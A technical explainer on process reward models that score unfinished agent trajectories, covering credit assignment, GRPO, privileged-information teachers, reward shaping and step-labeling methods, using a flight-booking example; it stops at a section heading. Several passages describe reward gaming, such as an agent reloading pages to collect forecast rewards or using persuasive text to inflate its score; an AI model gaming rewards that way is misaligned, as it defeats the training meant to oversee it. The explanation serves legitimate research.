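# Process reward models that score partial agent trajectories without seeing final outcomes

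## What is a rater that scores an unfinished agent trajectory?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a longer piece of work, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the finished whole. Researchers first built PRMs to check worked solutions in mathematics and have since adapted them to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in an environment over many steps, for example by calling tools or browsing websites. Some PRMs can score a step while the attempt is still in progress, but their training usually draws on information that exists only after an attempt is over.

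### A task with three steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight for under $300. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, defines a task as a desired end state and a check for whether the agent has reached it. One of its examples is booking an itinerary under constraints. For the flight, the check runs once, at the end, and returns pass or fail.

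The agent searches for flights on the right date, and the website returns a list with a refundable fare at $280 and a non-refundable one at $240. The agent chooses the $240 fare, then books it by entering the passenger's details and paying. The ticket is non-refundable, so the check returns fail.

A *step* here is an action by the agent and the observation that comes back (many papers call this a turn). The *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps in an attempt, a *prefix* is the trajectory up to and including some step, and the *outcome* is the final pass or fail. A *reward* is a number that a training procedure attaches to behaviour, in this case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The *policy* is the model that picks the actions. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions given the history so far, so the same policy can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The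 *harness* is the software that runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the agent because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

The *value* of a point in a trajectory is the expected outcome if the current policy carries on from there. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods divide up credit, writes it as V(s) = E[R | s], where s is the situation and R the final reward. Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] is the expected reward once the agent has taken action a in that situation. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between the two:

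A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With a pass/fail reward, V is just the probability of passing. Some invented numbers make this concrete. At the outset the policy passes the flight task half the time. Half of its searches are good, and after a good search it passes 70% of the time; the other half are sloppy (one airline only, say), and then it passes 30% of the time. After a good search it picks the refundable fare three times in four, and from there it passes 90% of the time. If it picks the $240 fare it still passes 10% of the time, because now and then it reads the conditions on the payment page and switches. For the failed trajectory this gives:

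| Step | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the right date | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Choose the $240 fare | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Pay for it | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The advantages add up to −0.5, the gap between the result and the result expected at the start. The sum is exact only because this imaginary website always responds to an action in the same way. If its responses varied, luck would account for part of the gap. People who train real agents don't have such a table. They have trajectories that end in a pass or a fail, and *credit assignment* is the problem of working out from these how much each step contributed.

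### Why one final reward misplaces blame

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, doesn't attempt this division. It came out with DeepSeekMath, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, and it works by sampling several attempts at the same task and comparing them with one another. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the calculation for attempt i in a group with rewards r:

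Â_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the attempt receives this one number. If two of four attempts at the flight task pass, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a passing attempt gets +1 and every token in a failing attempt gets −1. In the failed trajectory above, the sensible search and the choice that ruined the attempt both get −1, and the update pushes the policy away from both. If all four attempts had failed, the numerator would be zero for every attempt and the group would provide no signal.

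A good search that leads to a pass 70% of the time still collects +1 more often than −1 over many such groups, so its average is about +0.4, which has the right sign. But the signal is noisy, and the noise gets worse with length. Zhang considers a single reward per attempt workable when the attempt is one long answer to a maths problem. Agent trajectories run from ten turns to more than a hundred, and in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For 100 turns with a pass/fail reward, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse than in the single-turn case. That figure comes from a scaling argument about variance, so it is at best an indication of the problem's size. The survey also cites experiments. In one, standard training with a single reward per attempt failed to produce effective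 multi-turn behaviour, while a method with finer credit succeeded. In another, agents trained with the coarse reward ended up repeating themselves.

In the variant of GRPO with process supervision, each intermediate step earns its own reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. A process reward model is the obvious candidate to supply those step rewards. Zhang treats such models as a form of credit assignment, arguing that scoring each step amounts to dividing up the final reward. That seems a little hasty, since a score can measure whether a step is correct without measuring how much it mattered.

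### What the rater reads

Process reward models differ in what they read before scoring a step, such as the agent's choice of the $240 fare. The name doesn't specify what a given model reads.

- A prefix-only rater reads the user's request, the search, the list of results and the choice, and nothing later.
- A full-trajectory rater also reads the payment and the confirmation page, but not the verdict of the final check.
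- An outcome-informed rater reads the whole trajectory together with the verdict, or with a reference answer such as a list of acceptable fares.

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes a prefix-only rater for mathematics. Its model outputs p(E_t | Q, s_≤t), the probability that step t contains an error given the question Q and the steps up to and including t. The step's reward is the probability that it contains no error. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the general form, which also uses no steps after t, as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1:t)), where x is the problem, f is the trained model and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1.

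Many systems that are called process reward models, or do the same job, rate full trajectories. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a judge model a maths problem with the complete solution and requires a yes-or-no verdict on every step. The verifier in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also receives the complete solution and must identify the first incorrect step. In *STRIDE* (2026), the verifier writes an analysis and a verdict for each step, then an overall verdict. Zheng and colleagues' list of process reward models includes BiPRM, which adds a second pass from right to left so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones. It also includes SPARE, which rates intermediate steps using a reference and so belongs with the outcome-informed raters.

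The two sorts of hindsight are hard to separate in practice, because a rater given the full trajectory can sometimes determine the outcome even when the verdict is withheld. A complete maths solution ends in an answer that a competent judge can check, and the airline's confirmation page may well show that the ticket is non-refundable.

A rater that reads only an unfinished trajectory can still be trained on labels from people who knew the correct answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict each step's label from the solution prefix ending in that step. The labelers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which the researchers withheld to avoid biasing them towards one route. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed their annotators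 the reference solution as well. Both models are prefix-only raters that learned from people with *privileged information*, meaning information available during training but not when the trained model is in use.

### What a prefix-only rater is for

A rater that needs the end of the trajectory is no help to an agent halfway through. (One can feed a full-trajectory rater an unfinished attempt, but for the latest step it then has nothing later to read, and is in the same position as a prefix-only rater.)

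The most direct use of a rater is to choose among candidate actions. The policy proposes several next actions, the rater scores each, and the agent carries out the best. The rater therefore has to score each action without the observation that would normally follow it in the prefix. Uesato and colleagues did the equivalent for mathematics during training. At each point they sampled 96 candidate steps, kept the one with the highest score and continued from it, for at most 15 steps. At test time, they found it slightly better to sample 96 complete solutions and choose at the end; choosing after every step raised the rate of wrong answers by one to two percentage points. Maths solutions can be discarded with little loss, but an agent booking travel can't buy 96 tickets and keep only the best one. Where actions have effects in the world, choosing before acting may be the only option.

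A rater can also stop an attempt that is going wrong. In the flight example, a monitor could halt the agent after it chooses the fare and before it pays. One time in ten the agent would have noticed the conditions and recovered, so the threshold for stopping has to weigh lost successes against money spent on the wrong ticket. Uesato and colleagues have early evidence from a similar use of scores. When their system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Those scores were for complete solutions, however, so the result concerns when not to answer and doesn't show how early in an attempt a score becomes reliable.

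Step scores can also serve as rewards in training. Zheng and colleagues describe Math-Shepherd, an early system for mathematics that used step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning so that the policy could learn even when correct final answers were rare. The case for a prefix-only rater is less obvious here than in the other two uses, because the outcome is usually known by the time rewards are assigned.

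### From mathematics to agents

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained two reward models, both of which output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. For the outcome-supervised model, every step of a solution carried the same label, which was whether the final answer was right. For the process-supervised model, annotators marked the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A major mistake could be a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The outcome-supervised model was also a prefix-only rater, because its input at each step contained only the solution so far. Its score after a step estimated value, the chance that the final answer would be right.

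The two models performed similarly. When they were used to choose among sampled solutions, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with the outcome-supervised model and 14.1% with the process-supervised model. Among solutions with a correct answer, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively contained a faulty step, a gap far smaller than the disagreement among annotators. Surprisingly, the outcome-supervised model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn against generalising beyond mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, because in other domains bad behaviour may well help to produce a highly rated result.

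Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions, while the earlier study had fewer than 10,000 step labels. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, the process reward model solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. It beat the outcome reward model regardless of the number of samples. On exam questions too recent to be in the underlying model's training data, the process reward model solved 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%. The two reward models had trained on different data, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of feedback, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans. Feedback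 on steps again gave better results. They attribute this to credit assignment, because a model trained only on the fact that a long solution failed has to infer where it went wrong. They used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Labelers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant that the step was correct and reasonable but brought the solution no closer. The neutral label matters more for agents than it did for mathematics. But even in mathematics, many attempts got stuck in long runs of neutral steps during an early phase of data collection, when labelers built up solutions one step at a time.

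Human labels on this scale are expensive, and later work on mathematics often replaced them with labels from repeated continuation, which means restarting from a step many times and counting how often the answer is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that human labeling and repeated continuation are still the main sources of labels, though it derives its own from a formal proof checker.

Agent actions lack the clear standard of correctness that arithmetic steps have. If the flight agent runs a second search for the day before, that isn't an error, and it may find a better fare or only use up time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from how things eventually turned out. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a related difficulty for systems that answer questions by retrieving documents, where a rater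 has to judge both whether the reasoning holds and whether the retrieved passages support it. It also notes that research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning. Of the 42 credit-assignment papers that Zhang's survey examined in full, 32 proposed a way to address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps, more than addressed any other difficulty on the survey's list.

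Repeated continuation has problems too. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it relies on going back to an earlier point and trying again, which an agent can't do after sending an email or deleting a file. The flight agent can't do it either once it has paid for a non-refundable ticket. A simulated booking site would avoid this problem if it behaved enough like the real one. Oh and colleagues add that long trajectories make human labelling prohibitively expensive and that raters trained for one domain often fail in another, so a developer who pays for a careful flight-booking rater may have to start again for email.

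## What can a score based on a prefix know, and when does it measure a step's contribution?

A prefix-only rater learns from labels that depend on what happened after the prefix, so identical prefixes can have different labels. For example, an agent that has found a $280 refundable fare may book it in one attempt and lose it to another customer in the next. The rater's input is the same both times, so its score must be too.

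### The best score is an average

Suppose the rater trains by minimising squared error. Let h be the prefix, s(h) the score and z the hindsight label, which could be the final pass or fail (1 or 0) or a teacher's rating of the step. E[z | h] is the average label over all attempts that begin with h. The gap between score and label then has two parts:

s(h) − z = (s(h) − E[z | h]) + (E[z | h] − z)

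Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because for any given prefix the labels' deviations from their own average cancel out. That leaves

E[(s(h) − z)²] = E[(s(h) − E[z | h])²] + E[Var(z | h)]

Training can reduce only the first term, which is zero when the score equals the average label. The second term is the variance of the labels among attempts with the same prefix, and it doesn't depend on the rater.

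If 80% of continuations from a prefix succeed, a score of 0.8 gives the lowest average squared error. The error is 0.04 on the successes and 0.64 on the failures, which averages to 0.16. A score of 1 has an average error of 0.2 and a score of 0.5 has 0.25, in each case 0.16 plus the squared distance from 0.8. A larger model or more data can bring the score closer to 0.8 but can't bring the average error below 0.16.

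The average is only as good as the labels behind it. If a teacher tends to excuse early mistakes in attempts that ended well, the student learns the excuse as well. The average also belongs to the policy that produced the continuations, so a score of 0.8 is too low once a better policy takes over. (Some training losses pick out something other than the average, which a later section takes up.)

The remaining 0.16 may be luck, or it may come from facts that the teacher had and the prefix lacks. Suppose that in half of all flight tasks the airline refunds in cash, and the agent always passes. In the other half it refunds only in vouchers, and the agent passes 60% of the time. The agent hasn't opened the page with the conditions, so the prefix doesn't reveal which case this is. Writing u for the missing fact, the variance splits again:

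Var(z | h) = E[Var(z | h, u) | h] + Var(E[z | h, u] | h)

The first part is luck, including the agent's own randomly sampled later choices. It is 0 in the cash half and 0.24 in the voucher half, or 0.12 on average. The second part, 0.04, comes from the missing fact. The agent could remove it by opening the conditions page, which would put the fact into the prefix and move the best score to 1 or 0.6. The two parts can't be told apart from the rater's error alone, since a prefix with 0.16 of pure luck would produce the same error.

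The floor also differs from step to step. In the previous section's flight example, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25 at the start, 0.21 after a good search and 0.09 once the agent has chosen a fare. A rater with higher error on early steps than on late ones may therefore be equally good at judging both.

### What a teacher with more information can add

A teacher given the refund conditions could label the prefix 1 or 0.6, depending on those conditions, and ignore how the attempt ended. These labels still average 0.8, so the student's target doesn't change. But their variance is 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the outcomes, so the student needs only about a quarter as many labels to estimate the average equally well.

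Vapnik and Vashist developed a theory of this kind of set-up in 2009 and called it learning using privileged information. Each training example has ordinary features, a label, and privileged information that is available only during training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy image classifier whose privileged information is an oncologist's written reports.

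In theory, extra information about training examples could let a classifier learn from fewer of them. For a problem that a classifier can solve without training errors, the bound on its excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For harder problems it shrinks as 1/√n, so matching what the faster rate achieves with a thousand examples can take a million. Vapnik and Vashist observed that a learner can reach the faster rate on a hard problem if it has the slack values, which measure how badly each training example violates the boundary between the classes. A teacher is unlikely to supply these values directly, but a good description of an example may allow the learner to estimate them.

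Lopez-Paz and colleagues turn this into a recipe with three steps. A teacher model learns to predict the labels from the privileged information. It then produces a probability for every training example, and a student learns from the ordinary features to match a mixture of those probabilities and the true labels. They tried the recipe on artificial data with 50 features and 200 training examples, and the benefit depended heavily on what the teacher had:

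| Teacher's additional information | Accuracy with it at test time | Student without a teacher | Student with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| A noise-free copy of the features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The values of the 3 features that matter, the same 3 throughout | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The values of the 3 features that matter, a different 3 each time | 96% | 55% | 56% |

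In the two successful cases, the student could in principle compute the teacher's information from its own features, and with the teacher's help it didn't have to learn how on its own. A noise-free copy didn't help significantly because it contains no information about the noise the student will encounter. With noise as strong as the signal, this student would reach only 75% even with unlimited data. The last case shows that relevant information isn't enough if the student's model is too simple to use it, as this linear model was for a nonlinear problem.

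For the flight agent, a teacher that learns to weigh a refund line already in the search results resembles the third row, while a teacher that has read a page the agent never opened resembles the second. The rows come from small simulations with logistic regression, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the benefit would be for a language model. In a further test on images of handwritten digits, the teacher's benefit shrank as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if the teacher mainly reduces the number of examples needed.

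Reinforcement learning has its own version of the question. Many methods train a critic, a model that estimates value, alongside the actor, which is the policy. Only the actor has to run after training, so the critic can read things that the actor can't, such as the hidden state of a simulator. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that this is sound if the critic reads the history as well. With u now standing for the hidden state,

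V(h) = E[V(h, u) | h]

so the better-informed values average out to exactly the value that a prefix-only rater should output. A critic that reads only the hidden state has no such guarantee, because the state doesn't show what the agent has found out. In one of their test tasks the agent stands at a fork between heaven and hell and can learn which way is which by first visiting a priest. Say that an agent that has made the visit always chooses correctly, one that hasn't does so half the time, and half of all agents make the visit. A critic that reads only the map gives both kinds of agent 0.75, when the correct values are 1 and 0.5, and it provides no reason to visit the priest.

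The experiments, on eight navigation tasks with 20 runs each, mostly agreed with the theory. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the others throughout and was the only one to learn the two heaven-and-hell tasks at all. The critic with only the state was competitive in just one task. By the same reasoning, a hindsight teacher that reads a reference answer and the current web page, but not the steps so far, would misjudge agents similarly.

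Baisero and Amato conjecture that the hidden state makes the value easier to learn by serving as a ready-made summary of the history. They reject the natural explanation that the state makes the values more informative for the policy, because the policy's update requires V(h) and nothing contains more of the right information than V(h). Their conjecture fits well with the digit images, where the teacher mattered most when data were scarce.

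### What survives in the student

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove closely related results for language models. Their student is a policy that solves mathematics problems rather than a rater, and their prefixes end at a token rather than a step. The student writes a complete solution. A teacher, which starts as a copy of the student, reads that solution and a reference solution and gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's text. The student learns to match those probabilities from the prefix alone.

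The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write q_U for the teacher's distribution given the privileged material U, q̄ for its average over everything that U could be given the prefix, and π for the student. Feng and colleagues show that

E[KL(q_U ‖ π)] = E[KL(q_U ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ π)]

This has the same form as the squared-error result. The student's best choice is the teacher's average, and the first term stays the same whatever the student does. That term is the mutual information between the teacher's token and U, given the prefix, which is roughly how much the teacher's choice depends on information the student doesn't have access to. Feng and colleagues don't train a rater, but the algebra holds for any set of options, including the "good" and "bad" labels of a rater trained with this loss.

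A teacher that always passes the verifier can still teach the student nothing. In the proof, a solution is a string of T bits, and the verifier accepts it only if all the bits are the same. The student flips a fair coin for each bit, so with ten bits it passes once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished string and writes that bit in every position, so it always passes. But given any prefix that ends before the last bit, that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over the possible endings, the teacher's choices are therefore a fair coin, which is what the student already uses. A student that sees only the prefix could pass every time by repeating its first bit, but averaging this teacher's choices doesn't reveal that method.

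They also show when some of the teacher's signal survives averaging. Suppose that from some prefix the student passes 70% of the time after token A and 30% after token B. The teacher raises A's probability by 0.3 after reading one kind of attempt and lowers it by 0.1 after reading another, equally common kind. The average shift is +0.1, so the student's chance of passing rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Shifts of +0.2 and −0.2 would have cancelled. This calculation assumes that the student writes everything after the token, so a teacher's success matters little if it depends on a continuation the student wouldn't produce. The average shift also depends on how often the student fails. If the teacher changes nothing after reading successful attempts and the student fails from a given prefix 20% of the time, the student's target moves only a fifth as far as the teacher's average shift after failures.

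A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 42.8% on three competition benchmarks when its teacher was given only the reference solution. Giving the teacher the student's attempt too raised this to 43.4%, and training the teacher without the attempt gave 42.9%. Combining the attempt with training gave 48.4%. Access to hindsight alone therefore added very little, and most of the gain appeared only when the teacher was also trained to succeed while staying close to the student. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a single run gained 0.8 points, but one benchmark got worse. The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't really test it, because the theorems describe exact minimisation of the loss and the implementation clips the loss.

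### From a forecast to credit

Even a perfect average of outcomes is only a forecast from the situation after a step, not a measure of how much the step changed that situation. Suppose an agent trying to book a flight has a 0.5 chance of passing before it searches, 0.8 after the search, and 0.3 after it tries to pay. The search changed the forecast by +0.3, and the attempt to pay changed it by −0.5. If the agent had reloaded the results page between the two, the forecast would have stayed at 0.8. With the forecast as the raw score, the useless reload would get the same 0.8 as the search, even though it changed the forecast by zero.

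The change is a better measure, but it combines the agent's choice with the environment's response. Let h′ be the prefix after the response. Then

V(h′) − V(h) = [Q(h, a) − V(h)] + [V(h′) − Q(h, a)]

where the first bracket is the advantage of the action and the second is chance. Say that nine times in ten the payment goes through and the forecast rises to 0.9. One time in ten the session expires, the fare sells out and the forecast drops to 0.3. Before the website responds, the action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, so trying to pay had an advantage of +0.04. When the session expires, the step still gets −0.5, of which −0.54 is bad luck.

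Over many attempts the luck averages out and the mean change is +0.04, so a training procedure with enough data can work with changes in forecast, as actor–critic methods routinely do. Averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether this one payment was a mistake. A rater can remove the luck by scoring the action before the response arrives and subtracting the forecast from just before the action. The result here is 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04. An error of 0.05 in either score would hardly matter in a forecast, but it is enough to reverse the sign of this difference.

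A step's contribution also depends on what the action is compared with. If the policy opens the booking website in every attempt, that step has an advantage of zero because it is no better than what the policy does on average, but it is indispensable compared with doing nothing. Zhang makes the reference explicit by defining credit as the expected difference in reward between the action taken and a reference action, with the starting state and the policy for later steps held fixed. Each choice of reference gives a different quantity, so a step has no single true contribution.

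One way to measure such a difference is to restore the state from before the action, run both alternatives many times and compare the results. Zhang proves that this comparison is unbiased if the two branches share everything that comes afterwards. Logged text may not be enough to measure the difference, even in unlimited quantities. For example, an agent might pay by card in half its attempts and by voucher in the other half, depending on a saved setting that the log doesn't record, and pass every time. If a card would have worked in every attempt and a voucher only where the agent used one, the card's pass rate is 50 percentage points higher. If the reverse is true, the voucher's is higher by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so a rater that learns only from them can't determine even whether choosing the card deserves positive or negative credit.

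In this example, an unrecorded influence on the agent's choice causes the problem. The problem doesn't arise if the agent chooses at random from probabilities based on a fully logged context and sometimes tries both options. It may arise in logs of human users or logs with part of the context missing. Zhang holds that scores from process reward models and critics are only proxies for credit until someone has checked them against actual continuations or interventions, which seems right.

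### Rewards that cancel out

People who want step scores for training may not need exact credit. They mainly need rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward with the second property. It starts from a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward of each step

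F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Here the state is the agent's history, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1, with smaller values making later rewards count for less. A forecast of success is a natural choice of potential. With γ = 1, the additional reward is then the change in forecast.

When these changes are summed over an attempt, every intermediate forecast appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends remain:

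(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_N − Φ_{N−1}) = Φ_N − Φ₀

Every attempt at the task has the same starting potential Φ₀, and the method sets the final potential to zero. If an attempt has forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 and then fails, its additional rewards are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.3, which add up to −0.5. If an attempt has forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and then passes, its additional rewards are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9, which also add up to −0.5, and it gets the outcome reward of 1. The two totals differ by exactly 1, as they would without the additional rewards.

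Using raw forecasts as rewards instead lets an agent gain reward by adding steps. The successful attempt collects 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 plus the outcome reward, for a total of 3.2. An agent that reloads the results page forty times at a forecast of 0.8 collects 32 without booking anything. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. With a potential, riding away from the goal would lose as much reward as riding the same distance back gains, so a full circle would add nothing.

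The theorem guarantees that the same policies are optimal with and without the additional rewards in a Markov decision process, where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Without discounting, the guarantee also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that the potential there is zero. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, only rewards of this form can give the guarantee.

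Some of these conditions are easy to break. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) constructs a case with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor above 10/99, the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, which for an agent includes running out of steps. Otherwise an agent could use persuasive text to raise its forecast to 0.9, run out of steps and keep the added reward.

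The additional rewards also have to accompany the outcome reward. On their own, with the final potential at zero, they add up to the same number for every attempt and give the policy nothing to aim for. (Using the outcome itself as the last forecast, in place of a separate reward, comes to the same thing as keeping both.)

The potential must depend only on the history so far. A prefix-only rater always meets this condition because its input contains nothing later. A rater given the whole attempt may score the same opening differently depending on what the agent did afterward. Its initial potential, Φ₀, is then no longer constant, and the policy can gain reward by influencing it.

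The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. Random potentials would also preserve the optimal policy, though they would hardly speed up learning. For any policy, the added rewards lower the expected return of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(h), so the differences between actions do not change. The theorem can therefore show that step rewards are safe to add, but it provides no evidence that they measure a step's contribution.

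The cancellation of the rater's changes in forecast also depends on training adding up the rewards unchanged. GRPO with process supervision normalises them first, which includes subtracting the group's mean from each. The total for a step with 30 more to come therefore has that mean subtracted 30 times, compared with three times for a step with three to come. This makes the total depend on the attempt's length again, even if the changes in forecast would otherwise have cancelled perfectly.

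## How do final results become labels for individual steps?

A rater that forecasts success needs a training target for every prefix, but a finished attempt gives only one final score. The method that takes the least compute assigns that score to every prefix in the attempt. Other methods aim for a less noisy target by rerunning the rest of the task from each prefix or by using the rater's own predictions at later steps.

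### Copying the outcome backwards

In the failed flight booking, the search, the choice of fare and the payment would all get the label 0. That label is wrong as a judgment of the search, which was good, but it's a fair sample of what can happen after such a search, and a forecast needs only that. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that, under squared error, the best score for a prefix is the fraction of training solutions sharing it that reached a correct answer.

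The proof treats every prefix separately. In practice, nearly every long prefix occurs only once, so the fraction of attempts with that prefix that succeed is 0 or 1, and a rater that fitted its labels perfectly would have learned only how each attempt ended. The rater can average over outcomes only by giving similar scores to similar prefixes, and how well it does this has to be tested.

In mathematics, Yu and colleagues used their rater to guide a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method solved 84.7% of the GSM8K word problems. In Game of 24, where the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, it solved 78.7%, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 solutions. They argue that when choosing between unfinished solutions, it is better to predict which will succeed than to check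 whether their steps are correct, because a correct step may not lead to the answer.

Copied labels are unbiased but can have high variance, as *Le Critique* (2026) notes in its account of value models for language-model training. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) judges copying to be more data-efficient than repeated continuation but less accurate. (A developer can also train on whole attempts only and extract step scores afterwards, which the next section covers.)

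### Running the rest of the task again

Math-Shepherd popularized labeling a step in a math solution by continuing from it several times. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that six of eight continuations pass. The soft label is 0.75, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.93. The difference between two such labels has a standard error of about 0.22, so a step that raised the chance of passing by 0.2 would be hard to tell from a useless one. Getting the standard error of a single label down to 0.05 would take 75 continuations.

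Hard labels discard even more. In the flight example, the agent still had a 10% chance of passing after it chose the $240 fare. With eight continuations, there is a 57% chance that at least one would pass, so that the choice that ruined the booking would be labeled good. With 16 continuations, the chance is 81%. Sampling more continuations therefore makes hard labels more lenient, even though it makes soft labels more accurate.

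The computation required also grows quickly with the length of the attempt. Attempts in the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites average about 64 steps. For an attempt of that length, running eight continuations from every step, each as long as what remained of the original, adds up to roughly 250 full attempts.

Researchers in mathematics have criticized these labels for other reasons. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on them rated steps less well than models trained on labels from humans or from a language model acting as judge. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to the limits of the model that completes the solutions, which may fail even from a sound step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes scores that are too high because the completing model reflects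 on its work, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a completion can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Most of these objections apply to labels for correctness. A rater that forecasts an agent's success should account for the chance that the agent recovers from a mistake. The flight agent notices the conditions and switches fares one time in ten, so 0.1 is the right value after its bad choice. The poor record in mathematics therefore isn't direct evidence about agents, though sampling error and cost are still problems.

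### Learning from later predictions

Temporal-difference (TD) methods avoid the extra runs by comparing each prediction with the one that follows. Let V(h) now stand for the rater's current estimate rather than the true value. The TD residual of a step is

δ_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

where r_t is the step's reward, which is zero until the end if only the outcome counts. After the last step there is nothing left to predict, so the second term drops out. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from step t onwards with shrinking weights:

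Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The new target for V(h_t) is V(h_t) + Â_t. The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much later steps count toward the target. With γ = 1, setting λ = 0 makes the target the next prediction, while λ = 1 cancels all the intermediate predictions and leaves the final outcome, copied back to step t.

In the failed booking, suppose that the rater predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the search and 0.1 after the choice of fare. With γ = 1, the residuals are +0.2, −0.6 and −0.1, and the estimates for different values of λ are:

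| λ | Search | Choose the $240 fare | Pay | New target for the starting prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.65 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |

At λ = 0, the search gets the right credit only because the predictions were already accurate. An untrained rater that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have residuals of 0, 0 and −0.5, and its targets for the earlier predictions would stay at 0.5. It would then take several rounds of training for the failure to affect the search's credit. Higher values of λ include the outcome in the earlier targets immediately, but they also add its noise.

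*Le Critique* advises against low values of λ in reinforcement learning for language models, because errors in the value model bias the training, and always sets λ to 1. That advice concerns predictions at every token. The outcome's weight in a target is multiplied by λ for each token or step between that target and the end, so with λ = 0.95 it falls to 0.6% over 100 tokens but only to 77% over five steps. A λ that is too low for tokens may therefore be reasonable for steps. Recent agent work also uses the token version. For instance, the baseline in *AttnSR* (2026) places the outcome at the end of the agent's last message and computes TD residuals over all the tokens that the agent wrote.

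### Two systems called AgentPRM

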